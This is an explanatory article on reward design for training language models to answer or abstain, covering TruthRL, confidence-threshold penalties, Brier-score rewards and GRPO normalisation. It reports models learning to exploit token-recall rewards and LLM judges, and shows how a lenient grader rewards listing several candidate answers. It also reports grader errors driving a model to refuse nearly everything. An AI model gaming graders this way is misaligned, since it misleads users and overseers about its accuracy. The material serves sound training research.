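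The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes rule-based rewards as resistant to exploitation. Its examples are mathematical answers in a fixed format and programs that must pass tests, where a rule can check the result itself. Token recall is also rule-based, but it checks only for shared words, so models can learn to exploit it. They can learn to exploit LLM judges too, so a developer should test the trained model with a grader that wasn't used in training.

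### Why right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing

None of the rewards described so far gives credit for "I don't know". The judge prompt in *MASKSEARCH* explicitly counts an evasive response as incorrect. Such rewards push a model to guess confidently rather than hedge, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues about both benchmarks and training. Under right-or-wrong grading, as with plain accuracy, guessing has a higher expected score than refusing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviews use this kind of grading.

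*EchoSpec* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with Search-R1's exact-match reward, then tested it on questions whose supporting evidence was missing from the searchable documents. Before this training, the model declined to answer 47% of these questions. Within 100 training steps, it declined only 3% to 14%, depending on the random seed. The released version of Search-R1 also declined less often than its base model on each of seven ordinary question sets, by 5 to 15 percentage points.

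OpenAI's proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold *t*, state it in the prompt and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A refusal earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, answering earns on average:

- *c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*c* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

This is positive only if *c* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1, 75% means 3 and 90% means 9. (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

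### A reward that tolerates "I don't know"

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with the simplest reward of this kind: 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Under this reward, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing when the chance of being right is above 50%. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong answer or a refusal. An LLM judge graded the answers.

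These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt. The refusal rates and the last column were calculated from the published figures.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Refused | Wrong over attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |

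The two-valued reward produced the most right answers and almost eliminated refusals. The three-valued reward produced about 4 fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, a good tradeoff for most uses. With two other judges, the hallucination rate of the model trained with the three-valued reward was 18.2% and 20.2%, so the improvement doesn't depend on a single judge.

The trade-off was less favourable on MuSiQue, a dataset of harder questions that the models hadn't trained on. The three-valued reward cut wrong answers from the other version's 73.7% to 15.9%, but it also cut right answers by more than two fifths, from 26.1% to 15.0%.

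Changing the reward for a refusal moves the threshold. With a reward of *r*, answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. On CRAG, the results were:

| Reward for a refusal | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The best reward for a refusal depends on how harmful a wrong answer is, which this experiment can't determine. The paper concludes that 0 is best because it gives the highest truthfulness score. But that score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the same as giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. The test therefore favours the model trained with those rewards. If the final score also gave half a point for each refusal, the model trained with a refusal reward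 of 0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

### Grader errors turn into refusals or lists

If wrong answers carry a penalty, the grader's mistakes can lead the model to refuse to answer. When Wei, Yang and colleagues replaced the LLM judge with a simple rule-based grader during training, the model refused almost everything. It got 3.6% of the questions wrong and had a truthfulness score of −3.6, which implies that it got about 0% right.

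False rejects could explain this. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of knowing the answer, but the rule rejects half of all right answers for their wording. The model's chance of earning the reward is then 40%, below the 50% threshold, so it does better to refuse. The grader's errors would give the model a low hallucination rate without improving its judgment.

A grader with too many false accepts would have the opposite effect. Take the three candidates with chances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 again, and suppose that the grader accepts any response containing the right answer. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and a refusal 0. Giving only the best candidate scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so the model should refuse rather than give a single guess. But listing all three scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the penalty meant to encourage "I don't know" would encourage lists instead. Anyone adding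 such a penalty should first check that the grader rejects lists and recognises right answers in different wording.

### Adjusting the reward to the question

A fixed refusal reward is the same whether the model cannot answer the question or usually answers it correctly. Two methods from 2026 use the model's other answers to the same question to distinguish these cases.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets the base reward for a refusal at roughly one minus the estimated chance that the model would answer correctly. If that chance is 60%, a refusal earns about 0.4 and an attempt averages 0.6. If it is 20%, a refusal earns about 0.8 and an attempt averages 0.2. Refusing still becomes the better choice below about 50%, but the gap between the two rewards widens as the chance moves away from 50% in either direction. The method also penalizes the model when it starts to refuse too many questions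 in a batch.

*CalibraRL* (2026) bases the refusal reward on the probability that the model's accuracy on the question is below a chosen level. This accounts for the small number of sampled answers, since three wrong answers out of three are weaker evidence of low accuracy than 16 out of 16. Both methods rely on the grader to judge which sampled answers were right, so a grader that rejects correct answers because of their wording would make them reward refusals on questions the model can answer.

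### Rewarding a stated confidence

A different approach has the model always answer and attach a percentage. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that ordinary right-or-wrong rewards make models' confidence less accurate. Its alternative adds a Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. With *v* as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *s* as the stated confidence, the reward is:

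- *v* − (*s* − *v*)²

Under this reward, a model with a 40% chance of being right scores 0.16 on average if it states 40% confidence, and −0.20 if it states 100%. The average score is always highest when the stated confidence matches the actual chance of being right, so hedging raises it only when the model's answer is actually uncertain.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward from OpenAI's thresholds. Multiplying the earlier rewards by 1 − *t* leaves the threshold unchanged and gives 1 − *t* for a right answer and −*t* for a wrong one. If *t* is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the model answers whenever *s* exceeds *t*, a right answer earns *s* − *s*²/2 on average and a wrong one earns −*s*²/2. Doubling these averages gives 1 − (1 − *s*)² and −*s*², which match the formula above.

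Rewarding confidence doesn't correct a lenient grader. Under containment grading, a model that listed all three candidates and stated 90% confidence would earn 0.81 on average, five times what it would earn by giving only its best candidate and honestly stating 40% confidence.

### Putting the threshold in the prompt

A user asking about drug doses and one playing a trivia game need different thresholds, so a model that follows whichever threshold the prompt states would be useful. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, trained a model on many thresholds with OpenAI's penalty, but the model behaved much the same whatever threshold the prompt stated.

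He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace much of the failure to one step in a common training algorithm, GRPO. For each question, GRPO subtracts the average reward of the sampled answers from each answer's reward, then divides by their standard deviation. Suppose the model gives one refusal and one wrong answer:

| Threshold | Rewards | After subtracting the average | After dividing |
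|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 and −1 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 1 and −1 |
| 90% | 0 and −9 | 4.5 and −4.5 | 1 and −1 |

The division erases the difference between a penalty of 1 and a penalty of 9, except in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and refusals, where part of the difference remains. Such groups were rare. He and colleagues removed the division. They also scaled down the rewards at high thresholds as training went on, so that the largest penalties didn't dominate.

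Across eight benchmarks, raising the threshold stated in the prompt from 10% to 90% increased the trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's refusal rate from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, which was still about 9 points below what the prompt required at the 90% threshold.

That average includes mathematics and science, and the results on factual recall were much weaker. On SimpleQA Verified, the model could answer only about 5% of the questions correctly. Over ten thresholds from 0% to 90%, its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 38.1 points, compared with 38.9 points for a model trained with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. It refused more often and so gave fewer wrong answers, but the answers it still gave were nearly as unreliable. A 30-billion-parameter model did only slightly better, with a shortfall of 36.8 points,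 and a model of that size trained to state its confidence had a shortfall of 36.7 points.

He and colleagues suggest that errors on SimpleQA Verified more often come from missing knowledge, which leaves a threshold fewer correct answers to separate from wrong ones. This explains the model's low accuracy but not why it missed its targets, because a model can still meet a target by refusing questions it can't answer. The training questions came from mathematics and from HotpotQA, where the 4-billion-parameter model missed its targets by only 1 point on average, so it may have learned to recognise when it is unsure only on familiar kinds of question. Gemini 4 Carbon's 5% rate of wrong answers on AA-Omniscience suggests that larger models can refuse selectively on factual recall. A developer who trains a small model to abstain should therefore test it on the kind of facts its users will ask about.
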